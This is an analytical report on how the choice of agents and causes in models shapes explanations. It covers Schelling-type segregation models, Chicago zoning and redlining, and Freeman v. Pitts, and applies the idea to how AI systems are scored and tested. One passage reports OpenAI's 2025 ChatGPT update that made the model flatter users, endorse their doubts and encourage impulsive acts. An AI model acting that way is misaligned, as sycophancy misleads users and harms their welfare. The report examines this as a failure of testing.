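# Individualistic and systemic explanations in computational models: does the choice of agents and causes predict which harms an AI system overlooks?

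## Agents, causes and levels of explanation

An individualistic explanation accounts for a social outcome, such as poverty, unemployment or racial segregation within a city, by the traits and choices of individual people. A systemic explanation appeals to the ways people affect one another, to the laws and institutions they live under, or to both. Social scientists have long argued over which to prefer. The question is also practical for anyone who builds a computational model of a society, because they must decide who acts in the model and what can affect the result before the model can run.

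Critics of computer models of segregation object that only households make choices in these models, so the effects of law, lending and planning look like personal taste. Developers of AI systems face a similar decision about what to include. They train and test their systems largely on outcomes for one user at a time, which may lead them to overlook harms that arise only across many users or that fall on people who never used the system. The terms needed to examine whether this happens are easiest to define using a real city as an example.

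### Three accounts of Chicago

In 2004 and 2005, interviewers in Cook County, Illinois, showed residents a card with fifteen houses, the middle one their own, and asked them to fill in the racial mix they would feel most comfortable with. Havekes, Bader and Krysan (2015), in *Realizing Racial and Ethnic Neighborhood Preferences?*, analysed the answers of 382 people who had looked for a home in the previous ten years. On average, white respondents described a neighbourhood that was 46.5 per cent white, and Black respondents one that was 36.8 per cent Black. Both groups gave their own race the largest share. So one account of segregation in Chicago is that households like to live near people of their own race and choose homes accordingly.

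These preferences are too mild to explain the city's segregation. The same white respondents lived in areas that were 73.5 per cent white, and the Black respondents in areas that were 66.2 per cent Black. Havekes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the white respondents may have overstated their taste for diversity to please the interviewer. Even so, the gap between stated preferences and actual neighbourhoods is large enough to justify looking for causes besides preference.

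In a second account, one household's move changes the situation of the next. Suppose a street has twenty homes, two of them Black and eighteen white. Each white household leaves once the Black share of the street exceeds its limit. The limits run from 10 to 95 per cent in steps of 5, so at first nobody wants to leave. Then the most tolerant household moves away for a job and a Black family buys the house. The Black share is now 15 per cent, so the household with the 10 per cent limit leaves. If another Black family replaces it, the share rises to 20 per cent and the household with the 15 per cent limit leaves. If Black families keep buying the empty houses, this continues until no white households remain, although ten of the original eighteen would have stayed on a street that was half Black. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous around 1970. Card, Mas and Rothstein,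 in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for this pattern in American census data from 1970 to 2000. They reported that in most cities white residents left rapidly once the minority share passed a threshold of between 5 and 20 per cent. Other economists have since disputed the result.

The third account starts with city government. In 1917 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisville ordinance that zoned by race, which ended a campaign by the Chicago Real Estate Board for a similar one. White residents turned to restrictive covenants, private agreements that kept Black households out of a property. In 1923 Chicago adopted a general zoning ordinance that did not mention race. *Race, Ethnicity, and Discriminatory Zoning* (Shertzer, Twinam and Walsh, 2016) compares the ordinance with the city's 1922 land-use survey to separate the zoning board's decisions from existing land use.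 Between the two lowest density classes, a neighbourhood whose Black share was one standard deviation higher was 27 percentage points more likely to get the denser zoning. A similar increase in the share of Black residents with roots in the South raised the chance of industrial zoning by 8 percentage points, when only 26 per cent of districts got any. Across the whole city, geography, transport and existing buildings predicted industrial zoning better than race did, but race mattered much more near the mainly Black neighbourhoods.

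Lending rules followed in the 1930s, when a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew the "redlining" maps of American cities. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, found that the maps reduced home ownership and house values and increased racial segregation in later decades.

### Who acts, and what counts as a cause

In a computational model, an agent is an entity with its own rule of behaviour, such as a household that moves when its limit is passed, a bank that refuses certain loans, or a user who accepts or rejects an answer. (Software that carries out tasks on its own is also called an "AI agent", which is a different use of the word.) A causal unit is the kind of thing whose changes can affect the model's outcome, and it need not be an agent. A zoning map, for example, has no rule of behaviour, but it is a causal unit in a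 model where redrawing it moves people around.

The only agents on the street of twenty homes are households, as in the preference account. But the street loses its white residents because of the order in which households react to each other, which a list of each household's preferences doesn't include. This loss is an emergent effect, a population-level pattern that interactions among individuals produce. The zoning ordinance is a structural cause, which is a law, institution or distribution of resources that shapes what individuals can choose.

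The distinction between emergent effects and structural causes comes from Durlauf, McMillon and Page (2025). In *Complexity Theory and Economic Inequality*, they contrast bottom-up forces, which arise from interactions, with top-down forces, which institutions, laws and social structures exert on people's preferences, beliefs and constraints. They use "systemic" only for the bottom-up kind. Most critics of individualistic models use the word more loosely, for explanations that cite emergent effects, structural causes or both. This looser sense is more useful for comparing their critiques, as long as each use specifies which kind of cause is meant. AI policy uses the word in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses "systemic risks" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society, while the EU AI Act applies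 the phrase to models that pose risks of large-scale harm.

Durlauf and colleagues also give a bare example of an individualistic model. It sets a person's income by the equation

y_i = β₀ + β_a·a_i + ε_i

where a_i is the ability of person i, β_a is what the labour market pays for ability, β₀ is the income of somebody with none, and ε_i collects everything unobserved. Now suppose a law shuts some people out of well-paid trades. The equation has no term for the law. Its effect will turn up in ε_i, or as a lower β_a if one estimates the equation for the excluded group alone, and in either case a reader could take it for a fact about the people. Nothing in the equation is false, exactly. It just has nowhere to put the law.

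Real cases mix the two kinds of systemic cause. When white parents withdraw their children from schools that are becoming more diverse, Durlauf and colleagues count the withdrawals as a bottom-up effect and the loss of school funding that can follow as a structural one. Chicago's covenants also mix the two, because they turned neighbours' hostility into legal restrictions on property. The distinction is still useful because a model can produce its results entirely through interactions between agents and include no institutions, as the street of twenty homes does. Pointing to those interactions does not answer the objection that the model leaves out banks.

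### Where to put the bank

Kincaid and Zahle (2022), in *Are ABM explanations in the social sciences inevitably individualist?*, list the parts of an agent-based model, the type of simulation in which segregation research has done much of its thinking. (Their answer to the question in the title is no.) For Chicago the parts might be:

- agents, here the households;
- the agents' own properties and behaviour, such as income, race and the limit at which a household moves;
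- an environment, which can be physical, biological or social, such as streets, prices and the zoning map;
- relations, both among agents (who lives next to whom) and among things in the environment (a regulator and the banks it supervises);
- aggregate variables, which record totals and averages, such as the segregation of the city as a whole.

The author sets the starting values, and the computer applies the rules repeatedly, storing the new values each time. Usually nobody can work out the final pattern without running the steps.

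A bank could enter this model as an agent with a rule, such as lending where prices rose last year and refusing where they fell. Its refusals would push prices down further, and the next year it would respond to the fall it had helped to cause. The bank could instead be part of the environment. In the simplest version, it is a fixed map of places where no household can borrow. Kincaid and Zahle describe a richer version by Hamill and Gilbert, in which savers deal with banks and a regulator influences the banks, so the environment has causal processes of its own. Either way, lending is a causal unit, because changing the map or the regulator's rules can change the result.

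The remaining option is to leave the bank out. Kincaid and Zahle point out that a model's environment and relations can be empty, and many respectable models have little in them. In a model of Chicago without banks, any household that wants to move to a vacant home does so. This is harmless as a thought experiment, but if somebody fits the model to real addresses, the effect of a refused loan can only appear as a household preference. The Black respondents in the Chicago survey lived in areas that were 66 per cent Black, and the fitted model would imply that they wanted to. But they had told interviewers they preferred 37 per cent, and had searched in places that were on average 40 per cent Black, so preference does not seem to be what kept them out of other neighbourhoods. Havekes and colleagues found that the gap between search and address was most likely among Black respondents with the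 lowest incomes. They detected no link to self-reported discrimination, though they had only 114 Black respondents.

Individualistic bias means giving individual choice more explanatory weight than the evidence supports. In *You Don't Have to Live Next to Me*, Vybornova and Verma (2025) criticize computational research on segregation in general for this bias, and suggest asking of any model, "Where is the rest of the world?"

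### Scoring and testing an AI system

Developers build a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, in stages. During pre-training, a model learns patterns from a very large body of text, images or sound. During post-training, the developers refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them against a set of reward signals (whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it), and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI then evaluated the new version by running it on sets of test questions, having experts talk to it, checking it for dangerous behaviour, and finally giving it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares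 their reactions, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, with reactions to the existing version.

A training or ranking goal that scores each output by its result for the one user who receives it is a per-user objective. In its simplest form the overall score is an average,

S = (1/n) · Σ r(x_i, y_i)

where x_i is the request of user i, y_i is the answer, and r is the rating of that answer to that request. No term compares one user's answer with another's. If a thousand students ask for an essay topic and all receive the same good one, S comes out exactly as high as if they had received a thousand different topics of equal quality. The variety of the topics is a population property, a feature of all the outputs taken together that no single one has. Its loss, when outputs or decisions grow more alike because they come from the same or similar models, is homogenisation. The formula also omits spillovers,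 the effects of one person's treatment or output on somebody else. A better cover letter for one applicant may cost another applicant the job, and r records only the better letter.

A/B tests normally assume no interference, meaning that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Economists make the same assumption in field trials, and Durlauf and colleagues cite research on early-childhood programmes where the assumption failed. Children who received extra resources also helped classmates who had not, so comparing the two groups understated the programme's effect.

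Real reward signals cover more harms than the formula does. A safety rating can penalise instructions for a weapon, which would harm people other than the user, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the safety tests able to block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. A tester can recognise this kind of spillover by reading one answer. But reading answers one at a time would not show that a thousand essays are alike, or that a labour market has shifted because everyone's letters improved. If the choice of units produces a blind spot, it should be for these aggregate effects rather than for harm to third parties in general.

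### The claim at three strengths, and its rivals

The claim that the choice of units determines which harms get overlooked can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

If a model or score has no term for a harm, that harm cannot affect its result. This is true almost by definition and needs no data, but it is easy to overstate. The harm may occur alongside something the score does include, as when users dislike the answers that hurt others. The system can also make the harm better or worse, although the score will not reflect the change.

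The statistical claim, which could be false, is that evaluators measure such harms less often than harms to a single user. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), recent reviews show that most safety evaluations examine individual responses to prompts that researchers wrote. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed three layers of testing (capabilities, interaction with people and systemic impact) and described capability tests as the main current approach. Both findings fit the claim, but neither shows that the choice of units is the reason.

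The practical claim is that people who rely on a model neglect what it omits. Vybornova and Verma argue that treating a systemic problem at the level of individual behaviour tends to yield remedies aimed only at individuals. In AI, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people who adopt a model commonly rely on the developer's reported results instead of running their own tests, so they can overlook what the report omits when making decisions. But an omission need not lead to neglect. Schelling, as Vybornova and Verma relate, left government action and class out of his model while stating that they mattered more to real segregation than individual choice.

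Commercial incentives and difficulty of measurement could predict the overlooked harms just as well. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources. They found that the developers' reporting on social impact was sparse, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Developers told them in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. A change in incentives can explain the decline, which a constant choice of units cannot. Effects on a whole labour market are hard to measure because they take years to appear and have many causes, and evaluators might skip them for that reason alone.

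The event behind OpenAI's account shows how tests can overlook a harm for reasons other than their choice of units, as rival explanations hold. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The tests missed the harm even though it fell on individual users, the units they were designed to examine. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but their approval was a poor measure of their welfare. However, OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after watching early use and feedback. People would be unlikely to notice a slow convergence in what millions of people write so quickly.

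Telling the explanations apart requires harms for which they make different predictions. If difficulty of measurement explains what evaluators overlook, they should check population properties that are easy to measure. The similarity of answers across users is easy to compute from stored outputs, so if evaluators routinely ignore it while running more demanding tests of single answers, difficulty is not the reason. Energy use also seems easy for developers to measure, since they can read their own meters, but incentives and the choice of units both predict that developers will not report it. Academic and non-profit evaluators help separate these two explanations because they have no product to protect. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly than developers did, as the incentive explanation predicts. If the same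 outsiders also neglect population properties, incentives cannot fully explain the neglect. Reuel and colleagues did not count evaluations at the level of society, so their figures do not show whether outsiders neglect these properties.

The most telling observation would be that people start to find and act on harms they had overlooked after a developer or the maintainers of a public benchmark change the units by adding a population-level measure, with no new law or customer demand. Even then, the explanations might not be independent. A company may score one user at a time because that is easier and because it sells to users. In that case, incentives and difficulty would act partly through the choice of units, and the test would be whether people who inherit the units without the motives still overlook the same harms.

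## Schelling's segregation model and what it cannot tell apart

The street of twenty homes simplifies an idea that Schelling set out in two papers. *Models of Segregation* (1969) contains two models, one of people standing in a line and one of people entering and leaving a single area. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) adds a third, set on a checkerboard, which people now usually call "the Schelling model". In all three, the only agents are members of two groups who care about the mix of people around them.

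### From a line of people to a checkerboard

Any reader can reproduce the line in a few minutes. Schelling turned a column of random digits into 35 pluses and 35 zeros. Each person counts the four nearest people on either side as neighbours and is content if at least half of them are of the same kind. Anyone discontented squeezes in at the nearest point where half of their neighbours would be of the same kind. After two rounds everybody is content, and the line consists of six solid blocks averaging twelve people each. Thirty of the seventy have no neighbour of the other kind. Nobody's preference required this separation, and a strict alternation of pluses and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

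On the checkerboard, people need somewhere to go, so some squares stay empty. The procedure is as follows:

1. Scatter the two groups at random over the board, one household to a square, and leave 25 to 30 per cent of the squares vacant.
2. Count as a household's neighbours whoever lives in the eight surrounding squares (five at an edge, three in a corner). Vacant squares don't count.
3. Call the household content if its own group's share of those neighbours reaches a threshold, such as one half.
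4. Move each discontented household to the nearest vacant square where it would be content, measuring distance in horizontal and vertical steps.
5. Go round again, since each move can upset people who were content before, and stop when nobody wants to move or nobody who wants to can find a suitable square.

Schelling did this by hand and followed no exact order of moves. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, points out that Schelling also left two cases open. If several suitable squares are equally near, Hegselmann would draw lots, and if no square is suitable, the household stays where it is.

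The board below is small enough to check on paper. It has six X's, six O's and four vacant squares, shown as dots. The threshold is one half, and agents take turns from left to right and top to bottom.

```
Start          After eight moves
X O X O        O O X .
O . . X        O . X X
X . . O        . O X X
O X O X        O O . X
```

At the start, each corner household has two neighbours, both from the other group, and every other household has only one neighbour out of three from its own group, so nobody is content. The X in the top left corner moves first, going diagonally inward to the nearest vacancy, where two of its four neighbours are X's. The O beside the empty corner has one O among its three neighbours. It moves into the corner, where one of its two neighbours is an O, and the O from the top right corner takes the square it left. Three O's now sit together in the top left. The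 X that moved first now has only two X's among its five neighbours, so it has to move again, one square to the right. After four more moves, everybody is content.

The O's are on the left half of the board and the X's are on the right. Across all households, 8 of 32 neighbours were in the same group as the household at the start, and 34 of 44 were at the end. That is 77 per cent, though each household had asked for 50 per cent.

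Edges matter a lot on a board this small, and the starting pattern is unusually mixed. Schelling's own board had 208 squares and 138 households, 43 of them discontented at first. When he worked outward from the centre, the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths, and the share of households with no neighbour from the other group rose from 10 to 40 per cent. When he started from the upper left corner instead, two-thirds of households ended up with no neighbour from the other group. The threshold matters more than the order in which households move. When households demanded that about one-third of their neighbours be like them, the final board was only slightly segregated, and segregation rose steeply as the demand went from 35 to 50 per cent.

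### One area with a boundary

The checkerboard has no neighbourhood boundaries, because each household's neighbourhood is centred on itself. The bounded-neighbourhood model has one area with a fixed edge, and everybody in it looks at the same overall ratio. People also differ in the ratio they will tolerate. Those whose limit is exceeded go "someplace else", which the model does not describe, and they come back if the ratio suits them again.

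Schelling supposes 100 whites who would all like to live in the area. The most tolerant will accept five Black residents for every white one, the least tolerant will accept none, and the rest are spread evenly between. If the n most tolerant whites live there, the last of them sets the limit, and together they will put up with

5n(1 − n/100)

In this example, 80 whites will accept up to 80 Black residents. If there are also 100 Black people with the same spread of limits, a mixture of 80 and 80 can last, because everyone inside is content and nobody outside wants to come in. An all-white area and an all-Black one are also stable, so the result depends on the starting mix and how fast each group moves. This is the model behind "tipping", the sudden turnover that economists later looked for in census data.

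The lasting mixture disappears if the number of Black people is halved to 50. However many of them live in the area, they will never accept more than about 62 whites, but whites keep arriving after that, so the Black residents leave. Schelling could restore the mixture by admitting no more than 50 whites, in which case 36 Black residents stayed. He got the same curve by changing preferences instead of limiting entry, assuming that the less tolerant half of the whites would not accept a single Black neighbour. He remarks in the longer paper that it makes no difference whether the missing whites "are excluded, or merely exclude themselves".

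### What Schelling left out, and what he concluded

Near the start of the 1971 paper, Schelling says that he leaves out all organised action, "legal or illegal, coercive or merely exclusionary". He also leaves out economic sorting, which would separate Black and white residents even if nobody cared about colour, because colour is correlated with income. He writes that his own subject might come third in importance, since organised segregation raises questions of civil rights and economic segregation raises questions of equity, and he does not claim that individual choice is the stronger force. Vybornova and Verma complain that people who use the model today tend to omit this caveat.

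He also doubted that the three could be separated cleanly. Fear of punishment can make people comply whether or not anyone would actually punish them. Near the end of the paper, he describes how banks and sales agents who refuse Black buyers in all-white neighbourhoods may begin to accept them in one neighbourhood once a few Black families have moved there, which directs the demand blocked elsewhere into that neighbourhood. In this report's terms, this is a structural cause operating within an emergent effect, but he discusses it only in prose and none of his curves includes it.

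In 1969 Schelling conjectured that individual choices add up to results with "no close relation to individual intent". He put it more strongly in the summary of his 1971 paper: "Inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns." In one run that tested this, households wanted three neighbours of their own group and did not care whether the other five squares held the other group or nobody. The final board was about as segregated as when everyone refused to be outnumbered. He also noticed that the curves of the bounded model fit people who like mixed areas and leave only when the mix becomes too lopsided.

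So Schelling's work is poor support for the view that people in a segregated city want it to be segregated. But nearly all the alternatives he tried were other individual motives. The exception is the cap on white entry, which he treats as a policy for keeping an area mixed. He never asks whether a rule for keeping an area segregated could have produced the patterns on his boards.

### Sakoda's checkers

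James Sakoda moved counters around a board in this way before Schelling did. He was a psychology student at Berkeley and one of the Japanese Americans whom the US government imprisoned after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Hegselmann, he spent nearly three years in camps, mainly Tule Lake and Minidoka, while working as a paid observer for a university study of the detention. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on Minidoka, and its 1949 appendix describes red and black checkers on a six-by-six board. Each checker steps towards its own colour in one round and away from the other colour in the next, and the colours end up in separate clusters with a gap between them. His computer version, which hardly anyone cited, appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1971, one issue before Schelling's paper.

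In that version, a small table sets how much each group likes or dislikes its own members and the others. Hegselmann shows that Schelling's checkerboard is a special case of this model, given a change to the neighbourhood and the moving rule. Sakoda ran the model with one table in which people like their own group and dislike the other, and with another in which they dislike the other group and are neutral about their own. The checkers took quite different paths but finished in almost the same places.

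Sakoda also considered power. His dissertation is about a few administrators trying to influence a large group who did not share their values, and he lists differences in power between groups as something to add to the model. A map of where the West Coast's Japanese Americans were living at the end of 1942 would show very tight clusters. Sakoda's model could produce similar clusters from attitudes alone, but historians know from the army's orders that the army forced people into the real ones.

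### Bier's rereading

In *The Simple Societies of Complex Models*, the sociologist Jess Bier (2018) takes a finished board with separate districts of O's and #'s and draws lines around the O districts, like the lines on a lending map. If the O's are white families and the #'s are Black families who cannot get a mortgage inside the lines, the board looks exactly as it did when everybody was following a mild preference. The modeller may therefore enter as the #'s preference something that is wholly or partly the result of coercion by the O's.

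She treats two cases as equivalent, arguing that a segregated board stays as it is in both. In the first, both groups are half tolerant and neither can move the other. In the second, the O's tolerate no #'s and can remove them at will, and what the #'s want has no effect.

Taken literally, this is not quite right. Where the two districts touch, some O's have # neighbours, and O's who tolerate none and can evict would push the #'s back until a strip of vacant squares separated them. An easy fix is to give the O's the ordinary demand that half their neighbours be O's, and to make the #'s content to live anywhere but bar them from the O district. The finished board then stays unchanged under either explanation. This is weaker than showing that both explanations lead from a random start to the same board, which Bier does not attempt, but it is enough for her main point.

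Her second, bolder claim is that if only one group is intolerant, segregation results only if that group can forcibly displace the other. Schelling seems to disagree, since both of his papers list the case where whites prefer white company "while the blacks don't care" among the ways people separate. But neither paper simulates that case on a board.

The small board above makes a fair first test. Keep the X's demand for half and let the O's accept anyone, so that they never move. Three moves are now enough to satisfy every X:

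```
. O X O
O X . X
X . X O
O X O .
```

Bier's claim holds. Only 18 of the 42 neighbours counted (43 per cent) are of the same group, compared with 77 per cent when both groups were choosy, and there is no clear boundary between the districts. If the X's refuse to have any O neighbours, even less happens. Every X is dissatisfied, but none has an acceptable square to move to because every square touches an O.

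But if we add three empty columns on the right, only the first touches O's on the old board. The other two have eight squares between them, and a household with no neighbours has nothing to object to, so all six X's move there. No X now has an O neighbour, although the O's have not moved and nobody has forced anybody to do anything. The X's intolerance and the empty land were enough to segregate the board completely.

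The outcome therefore depends on the number of vacancies, and Schelling's usual number is too small for the extreme case. Each group held about a third of the 208 squares on his board. If one group is scattered at random and never moves, only about nine squares can be expected to be neither occupied by its members nor next to them, which is too few for the other group's 69 intolerant households. Households with a milder demand have more room, since they can crowd into the vacancies of one region. If they filled every vacancy in half of the board, all 69 would just fit, but a third of the people living in that half would still belong to the other group.

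The outcome also depends on how agents are allowed to move. *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* (2022), a study of a related game, notes that Schelling-type models let discontented agents either jump to an empty place or swap with another discontented agent. If the board is full and agents can only swap, tolerant households never want to trade. Intolerant households can then trade only with each other, which leaves the map unchanged, so Bier is right in this case. She is wrong about the bounded-neighbourhood model, where households can always leave for an unlimited "someplace else". The twenty-home street lost all its white residents even though the Black buyers had no limits.

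Even in the cases where Bier's argument fails, part of it still holds. The X's in the empty columns stay apart from the O's only as long as the O's don't move. An O who doesn't mind having X's as neighbours may well change jobs and move to a vacant square next to them, and then the X's must move again. One group's intolerance can separate the two groups, but the intolerant group needs a barrier to stay separate without constantly moving. The barrier could be a law, a lender's refusal or just a price. Schelling's list includes price, since whites may live where Black households cannot afford to follow. Bier also objects that the model treats empty squares as available to anyone. In a city, somebody owns the vacant land and decides who may build or borrow there, and people whom nobody counted may already occupy it.

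### Same map, different forecasts

Two hypothetical cities have the same map, with Black households to the left of a straight border and white households to the right. In the first city, both groups want at least half of their neighbours to be from their own group, and no rule restricts where anyone lives. In the second, white households want the same, Black households don't mind who lives next door, and a rule bars Black households from the right-hand side. A model containing only households and a threshold of one half would fit both maps perfectly, so its fit to the second would not be evidence that the rule was harmless.

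If tastes soften, so that everyone who wanted at least half their neighbours to be from their own group now accepts a third, nobody in either city moves as a result, because people who were content before are still content. The difference between the cities appears only when households have to move for other reasons, such as work. On a square just across the border, three of the eight neighbours are from the mover's own group. That is 37.5 per cent, which was too few before and is now enough. In the first city, both groups begin to cross, and each household that crosses makes the next square more acceptable to others in its group. In the second city, only whites can cross, so the right-hand side stays entirely white even though its residents have become more tolerant.

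Suppose instead that tastes stay the same and the second city repeals its rule. Again no one moves in response, because the Black households had no objection to their old neighbours. But those who move for other reasons will now take any vacancy, even one with eight white neighbours, so some will settle deep inside the white district as well as along its edge. In the first city, where Black households want at least half their neighbours to be Black, none would choose such a square. How white households respond depends on their own limits. Those who want at least half their neighbours to be white will accept a few Black neighbours but not many, so the district may stay mixed for a while and then tip.

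The two explanations therefore predict different moves between neighbourhoods, but almost the same first new map after the change. They are harder to separate in a city that has had both the rule and the tastes, as Chicago did, because repealing the rule can leave the segregation in place. Schelling noted that economic differences might separate two groups enough to make them conscious of colour, and that equalising incomes later might not undo the avoidance that had developed in the meantime. Similarly, if a city remains segregated after its exclusion rule is repealed, preferences may well be maintaining the pattern, but the rule may still have created it and may have helped shape those preferences.

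## The charge of individualistic bias and the replies

If the same map can result from taste or from exclusion, a modeller who includes only taste may mistake one for the other. Vybornova and Verma, who are computational scientists themselves, argue that their field has been making this mistake since Schelling and that poor residents of cities bear the cost. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computational models of segregation contain no causes except the choices of individuals.
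2. Researchers who use such models can therefore conclude only that individual choices explain segregation.
3. Students, other researchers and officials take this conclusion as an account of real cities.
4. Governments then choose remedies aimed at individuals and leave laws, lenders and landlords as they were.

Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, a model could be one-sided without misleading anybody, and a government could favour individual remedies without knowing about the model. The essay supports the steps with examples, not with counts of models, readers or policies.

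### What the models can contain

Vybornova and Verma say that nearly all agent-based models of segregation descend from Schelling's, and cite only two exceptions. Later researchers have changed the rules of movement or added machine learning, but in most versions households still sort themselves by preference and no one else acts.

Kincaid and Zahle show that the technique doesn't require this. They go through six definitions of an individualist explanation, from strictest to loosest. The strictest allows only individuals and the properties each has alone, as in explaining a country's prosperity by its people's work ethic. Looser definitions add the physical surroundings, then relations such as living next door, then institutions as a fixed background. (The philosopher Karl Popper, whom they quote, compared institutions in this role to physical obstacles.) The loosest let institutions affect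 people, if the explanation also traces how individuals, or smaller organisations that behave like individuals, transmitted the effect.

Agent-based models can violate every one of these definitions. Their agents may be firms, central banks or governments in economic models, and parties in political ones. Kincaid and Zahle describe a model by Lars-Erik Cederman that contains no individual people. Its agents are states, and the behaviour of the democratic ones produces zones of peace.

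This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that agent-based modelling is individualistic by nature. It is a weaker answer to Vybornova and Verma, who object to what segregation researchers usually build, because a model that includes banks doesn't help a field that never uses one. But if the technique allows institutions, as Kincaid and Zahle argue, the fault lies with the modellers who leave them out, and other modellers can include them.

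The six definitions also help explain why people disagree about Schelling. His households react to their neighbours, so his model is not individualist on the strictest definition, but it is on a definition that allows relations between individuals. All of its agents are individuals, yet its explanation is systemic, because the separation is an emergent effect. Vybornova and Verma accept this and call the model a classic case of emergence, but they object that emergence is only part of the explanation, since large structures limit people's choices before anyone decides where to live. They therefore criticise the model itself for having no structural causes, which is correct and which Schelling said himself.

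They also trace the bias to mainstream economics, which they describe as treating people as self-interested, fully rational and always optimising. Durlauf and colleagues reply in effect that this description is out of date. Complexity researchers made the same criticisms decades ago, economists absorbed many of them, and Durlauf and colleagues now see "little current value in attacking economics" from the complexity side. They sort models of inequality into four classes, which deal with individual characteristics, social interaction, transfers between generations, and institutions and social structure. In an interaction model, for example, hard work may benefit a pupil whose friends work hard but not one whose friends don't. Two schools with identical pupils can then settle into different, lasting work habits.

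One of their examples bears on segregation. The rules for funding public services can separate people. When a district's own taxes pay for its schools, for example, affluent parents have a reason to live near other affluent parents even if they don't care who their neighbours are. A modeller could represent this with households as the only agents and the tax rule as a further causal unit.

So the first step of the argument holds for most models that descend from Schelling's, if Vybornova and Verma have surveyed them fairly, but not for economics as a whole. The taxonomy of Durlauf and colleagues covers inequality in general, so it does not show whether segregation researchers borrow from the richer models.

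### Whether such a model can fail

Vybornova and Verma call the reasoning circular. They write that if a modeller assumes individual choices explain segregation, the results will inevitably confirm it. They are right that nobody can use a model to credit a cause it leaves out. But the confirmation isn't inevitable, because a model of individual choice can fail to produce segregation. On the small board of X's and O's, for example, the two groups stayed mixed when only the X's cared who their neighbours were.

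A better example is the work of Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, on simulations of the Anasazi, a farming people of the American Southwest. He wanted to see whether the food their environment could supply explained their departure. According to Kincaid and Zahle, he concluded that subsistence alone did not fully explain it and that institutional or other cultural factors probably played a part. The explanation he tested included no institutions, but its failure gave him reason to think they might matter.

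Epstein compared the simulation with a detailed historical record, so it could fail to match. People usually compare Schelling's board only with the fact that cities are segregated, which a great many models would match. A poor fit shows the modeller that something is missing from a model of individual choice, but something may also be missing when the model fits, as in the two cities with the same map. Vybornova and Verma make nearly the same point when they say that a model can produce segregated patterns without explaining the segregation of real cities. If the error is to mistake a reproduced pattern for an explanation, it lies in what people infer from the board, and the evidence for it has to come from readers.

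### What readers take from the model

Some of that evidence is an anecdote from one of the two authors, who attended a university lecture on the Schelling model and asked whether people could use its results to trivialise systemic racism. The lecturer called the question irrelevant and said of the model, "It is simple and it works." None of the roughly seventy other students took up the point.

Urselmans wrote in 2018 that Schelling's model could demonstrate that large-scale segregation required "no deeply entrenched racism". Vybornova and Verma concede that this is not logically incorrect, but they find it misleading about a country where racism did drive legally enforced segregation. The geographer W. A. V. Clark had made a stronger claim in 2008, writing that Schelling's analyses suggested mixed-race neighbourhoods "are not likely to be stable". That is a forecast about real places, which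 the model can't support because it has no governments, landlords or lenders.

Other readers have drawn almost the opposite lesson. According to *Aging effects in Schelling segregation model*, the model shows that collective behaviour "is not to be understood in terms of individual intentions". *Extending Schelling's segregation model from self orientation to social orientation* describes segregation that can emerge "even when no agent desires it". Neither paper blames segregation on what people want. Still, the paper on aging effects also claims that the model has important implications for urban policy, which is a lot to expect from a checkerboard model. The quotations show that some researchers read too much into the model, but not how many do or whether anyone with power has acted on such a reading.

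### Preferences in court: Freeman v. Pitts

Vybornova and Verma do offer one case in which power was at stake. They write that Clark used the Schelling model in testimony before the US Supreme Court in *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992) to argue that desegregation policies were unlikely to succeed, and that his testimony helped weaken the enforcement of desegregation. The case is a good test of their third step, but their account of it needs correcting.

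The case concerned the schools of DeKalb County, a suburban area east of Atlanta. Amsterdam reconstructs its history in *Toward the Resegregation of Southern Schools* (2017). In 1969 a federal court ordered the district to desegregate. The district closed its remaining all-Black schools and sent children to schools in or near their neighbourhoods, and for a while only one school had a Black majority. By 1975 fourteen did, and by the mid-1980s 35 of the 97 schools did. Of those 35, 22 were more than 90 per cent Black. In 1986 the district asked the court to end its supervision. Under the precedents, officials did not have to remedy segregation that neither they nor other arms of government had caused, so the outcome depended largely on why the number of majority-Black schools had grown.

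The Supreme Court doesn't hear witnesses in an appeal, so any testimony from Clark would belong to the three weeks of testimony heard by the district judge, William O'Kelley. O'Kelley found that pupils were segregated because of "where black and white families chose" to live. He released the district from the part of the order on assigning pupils to schools, but kept the parts on teachers and resources. An appeals court reversed him, but the Supreme Court largely sided with O'Kelley and sent the case back for further review.

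Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion for the Court covers the research on preferences in one sentence, which mentions no model. Kennedy wrote that the district court had heard evidence that racially stable neighbourhoods were unlikely to emerge, because whites preferred a mix of 80 per cent white and 20 per cent Black while Black people preferred half and half. He added that resegregation produced by private choices has no constitutional implications, and that counteracting such population shifts was "beyond the authority and beyond the practical ability of the federal courts" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1992).

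So research on preferences did reach the Court, and it pointed in the direction Vybornova and Verma describe. But Kennedy cited it to support a finding that O'Kelley had already made. According to Amsterdam, the case reached the Court mainly because of a different question, whether a district could leave court supervision one part at a time.

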